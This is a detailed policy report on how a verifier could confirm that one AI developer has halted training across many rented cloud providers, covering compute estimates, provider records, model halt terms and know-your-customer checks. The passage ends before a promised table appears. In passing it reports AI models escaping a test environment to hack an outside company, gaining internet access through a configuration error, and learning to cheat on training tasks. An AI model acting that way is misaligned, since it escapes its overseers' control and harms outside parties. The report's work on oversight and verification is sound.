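# Verifying that one AI developer has stopped training when it rents its computers from several cloud providers

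## Whose machines frontier developers train on

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds AI models near the limit of what is currently possible. Two of the largest, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), own little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon, Google and a growing number of smaller providers.

Ownership of the machines matters if a developer has to stop training, whether it declares the halt itself or a government orders one. A halt here means a stop to defined kinds of training, from a stated time until stated conditions are met. Some of the computers keep running to serve the developer's customers, so a verifier (an auditor, a regulator or some other agreed body) has to work out whether any of them are training. The developer has an obvious interest in the answer. The providers have interests too,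 some of them as investors in the developer, but they keep their own records of which machines the developer held and for how long, and the developer cannot easily alter those records.

### Training and serving

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training changes the weights, but serving the model does not. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. A developer that has one can resume training from that point later, on other machines.

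Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage of training. The model predicts the next word or word fragment in a text, and the training program measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. This repeats over trillions of words. A single chip would need centuries, so the developer spreads the work over many thousands of chips, which exchange corrections at every step over very fast links. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud companies could help regulate AI, Heim, Fist and colleagues expected a frontier run that year to occupy tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with little traffic to the outside internet. Researchers measure the size of a run by its total arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

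In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as math problems or programming jobs. A checking program or another model scores the attempts, and the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which is the same computation as answering a user. A cluster doing RL can therefore look like a serving cluster for much of the day, except that its weights keep changing.

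Serving, also called inference, means running a finished model to answer requests. The developer loads the model's weights onto a small group of chips and runs as many copies of this setup as demand requires. The copies have little need to communicate with one another, and their load rises and falls with the number of requests. Developers also serve their models to their own staff and research programs, so not all serving is for customers.

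All of this can run on the same chips because nearly all of it is the same arithmetic, multiplying large tables of numbers. Heim and colleagues describe rented capacity as a budget that the customer can spend on one large training run, on several small ones or on running a finished model. In an April announcement of a chip deal, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it both trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Although a cluster with slow links between its servers is poorly suited to a large pre-training run, a list of the chips that a developer holds gives little more than an upper limit on its training.

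### How much capacity each developer has

The best public estimates of developers' computing capacity come from the research group Epoch AI, whose *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) measures it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The median estimate for the end of 2025 was 1.74 million for OpenAI, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million, and 1.19 million for Anthropic, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.72 million. Cloud providers owned virtually all of this capacity.

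These figures are converted from electrical power. OpenAI disclosed that its fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that OpenAI's additions each year matched the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling, and divides the power by what each type draws once installed. Epoch AI checked the result with a separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 and got 1.64 million, which is close. The Anthropic number rests on weaker evidence. It starts from a figure of 1.4 GW in a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. Because this is a rival's estimate, the modelers widened the range to between 1.0 and 1.9 GW. They also had to guess what share of the fleet was Trainium2, an Amazon chip that does less computing per watt than Nvidia's recent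 ones, and settled on about half.

These intervals are fairly tight for market analysis but far too wide for verification. The two ends of OpenAI's interval are about 934,000 H100-equivalents apart, enough for some 58 clusters the size of the one Meta used to train Llama 3 405B. That run used 16,000 H100s and was about twice the size of GPT-4's, according to Epoch AI. At an assumed 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed, 100,000 H100s would complete 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks, and 100,000 is under 6 percent of OpenAI's median. A verifier can use outside estimates to judge roughly how large the total ought to be, but has to get the total itself from the providers.

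The figures are also old. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays a report by Fortune. It had spent about $6.8 billion on cloud computing in all of 2025.

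OpenAI divided its 2025 capacity about evenly between serving models and R&D, so roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents went to R&D. Probably only a minority of that went to the large training runs that produce released models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only around $500 million paid for the final training runs of models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data generation and basic research. The press reports on which Epoch AI based its 2024 total put $3 billion under "training" and $1 billion under "research", so "training" in company accounts covers far more than final runs.

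Anthropic leans further toward research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) uses the company's stock-market prospectus to show that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of its $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. Free users may add up to 7 percentage points. At least 66 percent went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The prospectus describes all this capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", which suggests that there may be no fixed set of training machines for a verifier to inspect. If Anthropic stopped all training and kept serving its customers, well over half of its fleet might have no obvious use.

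### The providers

Anthropic's contracts are better documented. The company filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), and Tom's Hardware tabulated the deals named in it. But the prospectus also mentions other deals without describing them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter from Cape Fear Advisors, traces such contracts through other companies' filings. It found that a CoreWeave deal reported at $6.8 billion appears in a CoreWeave press release but in none of CoreWeave's securities filings.

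OpenAI has made no public filing, so the investor newsletter AIStockWire reconstructed its contracts from suppliers' filings and announcements in *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Becher (2025), in *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure*, listed the cloud deals signed up to November 2025. OpenAI has continued to sign deals since then, leasing a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, in August 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). In November, a smaller cloud company, TensorWave, agreed to supply it with AMD chips (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*).

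Signed capacity can be much larger than running capacity. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had reached 10 GW in the United States, but that figure counts signed capacity, including 3 GW signed in the preceding 90 days. Four months earlier, OpenAI's whole running fleet drew 1.9 GW. The table below covers only signed capacity.

| Developer | Provider or lessor | Chips | Signed commitment | Source |
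|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | Mainly Nvidia | $250 billion of cloud purchases, agreed October 2025 | AIStockWire |
| OpenAI | Oracle | Mainly Nvidia | $300 billion over five years | Becher |
| OpenAI | Amazon | Nvidia in the 2025 deal | $38 billion over seven years; 2 GW more by April 2026 | Becher; The Decoder |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | Mainly Nvidia | $22.4 billion | Becher |
| OpenAI | Cerebras | Cerebras | About $20 billion (by subtraction from a joint figure with CoreWeave) | AIStockWire |
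| OpenAI | Google | Not disclosed | Terms not disclosed | Becher |
| OpenAI | SB Energy | Not disclosed | Lease of a 10 GW campus | Deutscher |
| OpenAI | TensorWave | AMD MI455X | 457 megawatts over six years | Dina |
| Anthropic | Amazon | Trainium, among others | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic | Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Tom's Hardware |
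| Anthropic | Broadcom (equipment leases) | TPUs | About $161.2 billion in rent, five-year leases | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to May 2033 | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic | SpaceXAI | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic | Nscale | Nvidia | Up to $44.6 billion, into 2033 | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic | Lambda | Nvidia | About $41.3 billion, into 2034 | Tom's Hardware |
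| Anthropic | CoreWeave | Not stated | Reported at $6.8 billion | Cape Fear Advisors |
| Anthropic | AMD (hardware supply) | AMD MI450 | Expected to exceed $20 billion, first capacity in 2027 | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic | TeraWulf (campus lease) | Not stated | About 401 megawatts for twenty years, delivered 2027–2028 | Cape Fear Advisors |

The entries in the second-to-last column do not sum to a reliable total, because some are minimums, some are caps, and the leases may overlap with the cloud contracts. This is why the published totals for Anthropic vary so widely. In September, CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which carried a Reuters report, gave a total of at least $518 billion based on a confidential draft. By November, according to AIStockWire, an amended filing gave about $900.9 billion, roughly half of it future rent on leases that had not yet begun.

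Much less is public about which chips are already running. The clearest case is Project Rainier, the group of data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic. Its Indiana campus opened with roughly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic’s Multi-Cloud AI Factory*, and Epoch AI estimates that it held about 700,000 by the end of 2025, equivalent to about 470,000 H100s. Google promised Anthropic well over 1 GW by 2026 and up to a million TPUs, as Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) reported, but that doesn't establish how many chips are installed. Planned capacity can also be delayed or canceled. Tangermann, in *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, cites reporting that this had happened to roughly half of the data centers due to open in the United States.

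Anthropic owes minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses their machines, and it can leave those contracts only in narrow circumstances, chiefly when the provider commits a serious breach and does not fix it. Its agreement with SpaceXAI lets either side cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027. A developer that has committed to pay for capacity has little reason to give it up during a halt in training, so a verifier should expect to find many machines that the developer still rents and says are idle.

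### Forms of rental

What a provider knows about its customer's work depends on what the customer rents. A useful test is who controls the job scheduler, the program that queues jobs, assigns them to machines and logs when each one starts and ends. That log is the closest thing to a direct record of training. Most of the contracts are private and arrangements can vary from site to site, so what follows is only the usual pattern.

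The most familiar product is the virtual machine, which looks like a separate computer to the customer but runs on a layer of the provider's software on a physical server. The provider's systems assign each virtual machine to a server. The customer normally decides what runs inside, using its own scheduler. Many providers also sell a managed scheduler, which the provider operates and whose logs it may hold.

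A customer that wants full performance can instead rent whole servers without the provider's software, usually sold as "bare metal". The customer installs its own operating system and all the software that runs on it, normally including the scheduler. The provider still controls the power supply, the network switches and the small maintenance computer built into each server. It can switch a server off, but it has no software running alongside the customer's jobs.

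At the largest scale, the developer is the only tenant of a whole campus. Oracle and OpenAI agreed to develop 4.5 GW across several US sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*. The same article describes a 1 GW site in Milam County, Texas, where SB Energy builds and operates the campus while OpenAI controls the design, including how the chips are grouped and connected. A tenant with that much control over the hardware will almost certainly run the scheduler as well. Anthropic is moving in a similar direction with a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, in which other companies supply the land, the electricity and the day-to-day running of the building, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment. The "provider" is then at least two companies, a landlord and a chip lessor, and possibly neither has the records that a cloud company would keep.

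In the remaining form, the provider ordinarily runs the serving software and schedules the work. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their own cloud customers this way, through Bedrock, Vertex AI and Foundry respectively, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's models. Epoch AI notes that the developer may lack operational control over these machines and so be unable to move them to research. They made up roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. For OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, they amount to at most about a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet.

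Outside those hosted services, the developer usually holds the log that a verifier would most want to read. Anthropic has also built a coordination layer that distributes work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, according to UA.News's account of the prospectus. Anthropic can see all its jobs in one place, while each provider can see only its own machines.

### What the providers' records contain

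Heim and colleagues sorted the information a provider might hold into five kinds. They drew on providers' privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024.

| Kind of data | Examples | Does the provider already collect it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
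| Billing | Type and number of machines, hours of use | Yes | Very hard or impossible |
| Cluster | Power consumption, network traffic between servers | Yes, to keep the service healthy | Partly, by changing how the job runs, probably at a cost in speed |
| Server | How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Some providers do; existing tools allow it | Partly, at a similar cost |
| Workload | Code, training data, settings of the run | No | Not applicable |

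The data in the bottom row would settle whether a developer is training, but providers generally cannot inspect it. They design their services this way because no developer would rent machines from a company that read its code. Providers can therefore only infer training from the other rows. Billing data is the most reliable, because the provider creates it and the customer pays according to it, and it shows how much training was possible. Cluster and server data can narrow down what the machines were doing. Heim and colleagues judged it likely feasible to recognize large-scale pre-training and serving this way, but they did not express the same confidence about RL, and they expected the task to get harder if a customer tried to disguise its work.

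Their survey also describes the cloud business in early 2024, and the forms of rental have shifted since. On bare metal, the provider has no software on the server, so it may need the customer's cooperation to read how busy a chip is. A five-year equipment lease need not produce any record of hours used, since the rent doesn't depend on use. At a single-tenant campus, the building's operator can meter the electricity, but traffic between servers may pass through a network that the tenant designed and monitors. Where the provider hosts the model, it runs the serving software and can know much more than is shown in the table. A verifier who asks five providers for "cluster data" could therefore get five different kinds of data, with perhaps only a meter reading from a landlord.

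## Deciding what must stop and what may continue

Whether anyone can verify a halt depends largely on its wording. Providers' records list machines, hours, power readings and dates, so a verifier can check terms that refer to those. Terms such as "our most advanced models" or "higher-risk training" depend on the developer's judgment, so checking them requires the developer's internal records and some agreement about how to read them. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced partial pauses in 2026, and most of the announcements relied on the companies' own categories.

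### Kinds of training

The simplest rule would forbid any change to the weights of any model. It leaves little room for dispute, but a verifier could not confirm compliance from provider records. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples, and for a small model it can take a few hours on one server. To rule that out across a fleet the size of OpenAI's, a verifier would need the job logs for nearly every server and some assurance that the logs were complete.

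A total ban would also stop some safety work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that the company expanded during its summer pause. The system starts with activation classifiers, detectors that inspect a model's internal activity and normally have to be trained. The terms could exempt safety training, but the verifier would have to rely on the developer's description of the job, because chips draw the same power whatever the job is for.

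A halt on pre-training alone is much easier to check, because a frontier run occupies a very large cluster for weeks, but a developer could still keep improving its current models for months by other methods. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that governments were basing their rules on the scale of pre-training just as companies were turning to other methods, such as having a model reason at length before it answers. Developers train that behavior largely through RL. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, focused on pre-training but expected that agreements might later have to cover post-training (RL and fine-tuning) and even inference.

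If the halt covers RL, the verifier also has to check the serving clusters. Generating RL attempts looks like serving, so the verifier needs evidence that the weights on those machines stay the same, which billing data can't provide.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, is harder still. Producing the outputs is ordinary serving, and the training that follows may be small, yet it can transfer much of the large model's ability. A halt that covers distillation therefore needs records of both training jobs and what the developer does with its models' outputs.

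The remaining question is whether small experiments may continue. They add up, even though each one seems harmless. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent far more on small experiments and other research in 2024 than on final training runs. Developers also use small runs to predict how a large one will behave. If the terms exempt all experiments, most of the research can continue, and the developer may have its next large run designed by the time the halt ends.

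### Limits on size and capability

Most proposals avoid these problems by setting a size below which training may continue. The size of a run is the number of chips times the operations each performs per second times the length of the run in seconds. At 40 percent of peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes roughly 1.5 million H100-days, so about 16,000 H100s could complete it during a ninety-day halt. The table shows the same calculation for lower limits.

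| Limit on training (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in two weeks | H100s needed to reach it in ninety days | Ninety-day figure as a share of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 100,000 | 16,000 | 0.9% |
| 10^25 | 10,000 | 1,600 | 0.09% |
| 10^24 | 1,000 | 160 | 0.009% |
| 10^22 | 10 | 2 | Under 0.0001% |

The last column gives the accuracy the verifier needs. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips did, lets a verifier check it, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose the verifier of a ninety-day halt at OpenAI can account for 99 percent of the fleet. The remaining 1 percent could just about complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, so the verifier can't rule out smaller runs. To enforce a limit ten times lower, the verifier would have to reduce the unexplained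 share to 0.1 percent. These figures assume that the unexplained chips can work together efficiently, which is unlikely if they are scattered over many sites. But a developer that gets more than 40 percent of peak speed would need fewer chips.

The terms also have to define what counts as a single run. If the limit applies to each run separately, a developer can train for a week, save a checkpoint and call the continuation a new run. A limit on total training during the halt prevents this, but it also restricts a developer that wants to run many unrelated experiments. The total should include the computing used to produce and score attempts in reinforcement learning (RL), since weight updates may account for only a small part of the computing in an RL run.

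A limit on total training compute is easier to check if all permitted training must run on one named cluster that is too small to exceed the limit. For that cluster, the verifier needs to know little more than the number of chips and how long the developer held them, and doesn't have to ask what each experiment was for.

Limits based on a model's capabilities make poor terms for a halt, although they are closer to the danger that worries people. Nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it is at least partly trained, and a cloud provider cannot measure it. The assessment can also change. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might reach the level of cyberattack capability that the company's safety rules call Critical. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), further tests had convinced the company that Astra did reach it. If a halt had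 applied only to models at the Critical level, it would have been unclear for more than three weeks whether it applied to Astra, and OpenAI would have held most of the evidence.

### Start, runs in progress and end

A halt needs a start time that everyone knows in advance, down to the hour. Providers can then preserve their records from before the start, which gives the verifier a baseline. An announcement made afterward is much less useful to the verifier. When OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training for two weeks, it did not answer questions about when the pause began, Shepparton News reported.

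The cleanest way to handle a run already in progress is to stop it at the start time and save a checkpoint, which need not waste much work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic discarded three days of an RL run in February after its model, Mythos Preview, began to learn ways of cheating on its tasks, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. Being able to resume so easily also creates a problem for the verifier, because the developer could copy the checkpoint to another provider and continue training there.

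The developer can give the verifier a hash of each checkpoint. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. If the developer later resumes training from a file with the same hash, the verifier knows that the file is the registered checkpoint. However, the hash cannot rule out that the developer made another copy and trained it further, so the verifier still needs an account of the machines.

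The terms could instead let a run finish, but they would then have to specify how many more operations it may use. Without that limit, "finishing" could mean an extra month of training.

A halt can end on a set date, which is easy to check, or when the developer meets a condition such as "adequate safeguards". Someone has to decide when such a condition has been met, and so far the developers have decided this themselves. Restarts also tend to be gradual. After the security incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI went through its workloads one at a time to decide which could resume, and Anthropic restarted most of its reinforcement learning but kept some paused. A verifier would need notice before each partial restart, or it could not tell a permitted restart from a violation.

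### Generated data, research agents and partners

A developer can obey a ban on weight updates and still prepare for training after the ban ends, using only work that counts as serving under the usual definition. Its models can generate large amounts of text and code for later training. They can also attempt RL tasks while a checking program stores the scores, leaving only the weight updates for after the ban. These attempts are less useful than those from a continuously updated model, but they have some value.

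A ban on generating training data would again depend on the developer's purpose, since the same output could be used as a test result now and as training data later. A cap on internal serving is easier to check. It requires the developer to keep internal requests and customer requests in separate accounts, and to disclose how much output it stores.

Research agents raise a similar problem. These AI systems run on serving machines and do parts of the research themselves, such as writing code or planning experiments, so a halt that ignores them may slow the developer much less than it appears to. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying out a restriction on this kind of work, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to create its successors, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days.

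Security and safety work is exempt from the 14 days. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capability work, and that its announcement doesn't mention anyone who would check compliance with the 14 days or log which jobs used the new model. This is a good objection, because a cloud provider couldn't tell whether a coding agent was fixing a security flaw or speeding up the training program.

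OpenAI used a more practical boundary in July, right after some of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused frontier-model inference in its research clusters for jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. A verifier can locate a research cluster and inspect its network connections. The terms of a halt could likewise bar research agents from named clusters, or limit the total capacity available to them.

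Partners that hold the developer's weights could train the models themselves. When Amazon, Google or Microsoft hosts a developer's models for its own cloud customers, the weights are usually on machines that the cloud company operates, and that company has more than enough chips to train the models further.

A partner that has the file also needs the right to train on it. Microsoft's rights over OpenAI's models depend on the license between the two companies. The verifier has to read that license and its amendments to find out whether Microsoft may fine-tune the models or distill them into its own, and whether the license covers unreleased models and checkpoints. If it allows any of this, both OpenAI and Microsoft have to accept the halt.

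Microsoft would still be free to train its own models, because the halt applies only to OpenAI. A busy Microsoft training cluster therefore wouldn't show whether OpenAI had stopped. The verifier would need Microsoft to disclose which weights each of its large runs started from, and whether OpenAI's models had produced any of the training data.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic announced voluntary pauses in 2026, and neither company presented its pause as a halt for others to verify. The announcements still show how a developer is likely to word a halt.

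| Pause | What stopped | What the developer said continued or resumed | Dates given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, RL pause | RL on its latest models intended for deployment | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Two weeks, announced 18 August |
| OpenAI, largest RL run | One large frontier run | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Restarted 28 August |
| OpenAI, September pause | RL training and internal inference of frontier models | Not stated in the restart notice | 11 days, ending 1 October |
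| Anthropic, RL pause | Higher-risk RL environments on pre-release models | Most RL had resumed by 31 August | "Several weeks" |
| Anthropic, pre-training delay | Pre-training of its next model | Smaller-scale internal research | From November to at least January |

OpenAI's two-week pause applied to models "intended for deployment", which excludes models meant only for research. A provider cannot tell the two apart. OpenAI also kept a significant number of workloads involving Astra or cybersecurity on hold until it had moved them to more secure systems. The load on some of its clusters may have dropped noticeably in those weeks, but a provider could not have matched the drop to the announced categories.

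The largest run should have been simpler to check because it was a single job. But on 18 August OpenAI called it the "largest planned" run, and on 1 September it wrote that it had "restarted" a large run it had previously paused. If these were the same run, it is unclear whether any training took place before the hold. A registered checkpoint, or a statement that none existed, would have settled this. No single size limit describes the whole episode. In August, small training runs continued while the large one waited, but by September the large run was going again and OpenAI was holding back some smaller experimental runs.

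The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI resumed RL training and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October, according to its statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This would have been the easiest of the RL pauses to confirm from outside, because OpenAI also stopped internal inference, which should have left a good part of the research machines idle. The statement doesn't mention pre-training, however, so a verifier would have needed to ask whether the remaining load came from that.

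OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, had published weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the groups it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes. Their review concerned security, which is a different task from confirming that training has stopped.

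A cloud provider would have seen almost no sign of Anthropic's RL pause. An RL environment is a set of tasks and the program that scores attempts at them. Anthropic removed the environments it considered higher-risk but did not say what the freed machines did. If it ran other environments instead, the same chips would have kept working at about the same rate. Confirming the pause would have required both Anthropic's job settings and its list of higher-risk environments.

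Amodei announced the pre-training delay later, on 30 November, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he also calls a complete stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, and it may extend the delay. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei adds in a footnote that smaller-scale internal research continues and will offset part of the delay.

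Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic could audit this, since outsiders saw neither the original date nor the plan behind it. The newsletter accepts that there was some delay. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus had already disclosed one of "more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The criticism is right about the planned date, which no provider's records can establish. But the providers could probably confirm that no run of pre-training size took place on their machines between two given dates, and verifying a real halt would require only that. An outside evaluator with employee-like access could also look at the plan.

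None of the three posts that the companies published between 18 August and 1 September names an outside party that confirmed a pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that a White House official told reporters OpenAI had informed the administration of its plans to delay Astra's release, but notifying a government of a plan does not verify that training stopped. Anthropic wrote in its August post that pacing across the industry should be "legible and verifiable", but its own pause, which it presented as an internal safety decision, was neither legible nor verifiable to anyone outside the company.

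### Model terms

The terms below are for a ninety-day halt by one developer. They permit a small amount of training, up to 10^25 FLOP, on a named cluster. About 1,600 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would reach that limit in ninety days, though a cautious verifier would assume a higher speed and allow fewer chips. The limits on internal use and the notice period are for the parties to negotiate.

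The first clause forbids more than the verifier can confirm has stopped. Small fine-tuning jobs could go undetected on the other clusters, so the verifier should state the smallest run that its evidence rules out.

| Clause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. At a stated hour, the developer stops all pre-training, RL, fine-tuning and distillation on every machine it owns or rents, except as clause 2 allows. | Usage logs from every provider, starting thirty days before the halt; power and network readings from training clusters; evidence that weights on serving clusters do not change |
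| 2. Permitted training takes place on one named cluster that cannot exceed 10^25 FLOP during the halt. Producing and scoring RL attempts counts toward the total. | The provider's record of chips and hours; inspection of the cluster's network links to other machines |
| 3. The developer stops each run in progress, saves a checkpoint and does not resume the run during the halt, on any machine. | The scheduler's log of the final job; a hash of each checkpoint, which the verifier compares with the file used at restart |
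| 4. The developer keeps internal serving, including research agents and data generation, below a stated number of chip-hours per week. | Separate accounts for staff and customers; request and usage records; a declared inventory of stored model outputs |
| 5. No partner that holds the developer's weights trains on them or on their outputs during the halt. | The license agreements; a list of every place that holds the weights; a signed statement from each partner about the starting weights and training data of its own large runs |
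| 6. The halt ends after ninety days, or later if the verifier finds that the developer has not met the stated conditions. The developer gives seven days' notice of any restart, including a partial one. | Dated notices; the verifier's written decision on each condition; provider records up to the hour of restart |

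## Finding every account and cluster the developer uses

The model terms cover every machine that the developer owns or rents, so the verifier first needs a list of those machines. The developer has the best list but also the strongest reason to leave machines out. Its providers can confirm the entries on the list, but the verifier can find missing entries only by questioning companies that the developer never mentioned.

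### The procedure

The inventory has three parts:

1. The developer declares every contract, site and affiliate. The contracts include cloud agreements, equipment leases, chip purchases and building leases, along with capacity that a supplier has yet to deliver. For each site, the developer gives the address, the type and number of chips, their owner, and the dates on which it gained or gave up control of them.
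2. Each provider on that list sends the verifier its own figures for the same items, without having seen the developer's.
3. Every other provider large enough to matter signs a statement that it supplies neither the developer nor anyone acting for the developer.

The providers should answer the verifier directly, because the developer could alter an answer that passed through its hands. Financial auditors write directly to a company's banks for the same reason. Small mismatches between the providers' figures and the developer's will usually have ordinary causes, such as spare chips or different counting dates. Billing records are accurate enough that any larger mismatch should be explained.

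Without the statements from everyone else, the inventory can't reveal an omission. The parties might still be tempted to skip them in a hurried halt, because they look like a formality. Suppose a developer rents 1.6 million H100-equivalents from five providers and another 100,000 from a sixth, and declares only the five. All five confirm their figures exactly. The verifier's records all match, but the total is 100,000 too low, because the five providers have no reason to know about the sixth.

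Under the model terms, about 1,600 H100s could use up the whole training allowance in ninety days. If the verifier asked only providers with at least that many, a developer could rent 1,000 from each of three smaller ones. A cutoff of 400 would be safer, but 400 H100s draw only about 0.6 megawatts (MW), and many organizations that have never rented out a chip may own that many. A reasonable compromise is to ask every company that rents out more than 400 and every company that owns more than 1,600 for any purpose, because companies that bought chips for their own use can become suppliers. SpaceXAI, for example, trains its own models and is also one of Anthropic's largest providers.

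Chip makers can help find these companies, since they know where most of their chips went. Nvidia also sells through server manufacturers, so the verifier would need their records too. A chip maker can also ask its buyers who rents their chips. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that Nvidia will no longer sell to companies that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms, a policy it can hardly apply without asking. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in December that Nvidia had announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must adopt software that can track the location of its processors for US government audits. The software would help show where the chips are, but not who uses them.

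Some companies won't reply. Until they do, the verifier should count the capacity they could have rented out as possibly the developer's, which gives the developer a reason to press them for an answer. The inventory also goes out of date quickly because new clusters come online throughout a halt, so each provider should report any change within a few days.

### Know-your-customer checks

A provider can sign a statement in good faith that it does not supply the developer and still be wrong if the developer rents under another name. The usual safeguard is a know-your-customer (KYC) duty, which requires a business to establish who its customers are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes such a duty for companies that rent out AI chips, modeled on the one in banking.

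US banks have to identify their customers, assess the risk each one poses, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. They also have to identify a company's beneficial owners. Egan and Heim use the Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner, which is a person who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25 percent of it. For higher-risk customers, banks carry out enhanced due diligence, which typically means asking where the money comes from and watching the account more closely.

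Egan and Heim recount that from 1972 to 1985, regulators failed to enforce the reporting rules and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reporting, and also to more evasion by customers. Some split their transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, and others hid behind shell companies.

The proposed scheme for chips sets a threshold in total operations at about the amount used to train the leading models of 2023. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can keep a running total for each customer. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reaches the threshold loses access unless it has passed checks on its incorporation papers, directors, beneficial owners, the general purpose of its work and, where relevant, anyone to whom it sublets. After the checks, the provider watches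 for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose, such as training by a customer that said it would only serve a model.

Egan and Heim expected the cost to be modest because very few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model. Those that do normally negotiate with a sales team first, so the provider already knows a good deal about them. Financial firms in the United States, by comparison, spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance in 2022.

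*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to the US Commerce Department, supported an initial threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The threshold would have to be much lower for a halt, because an affiliate of the developer could rent 15,000 H100s for ninety days and stay just below 10^26 FLOP.

The verifier has to start with the developer and look for everyone who might be renting on its behalf, whereas a bank starts with a customer and looks for its owners. The 25 percent ownership test is a poor guide for this search, because a developer might own only 10 percent of a joint venture that reserves all its chips for the developer, or own no part of a contractor that does its training. The table lists what each provider would need to establish about its large customers.

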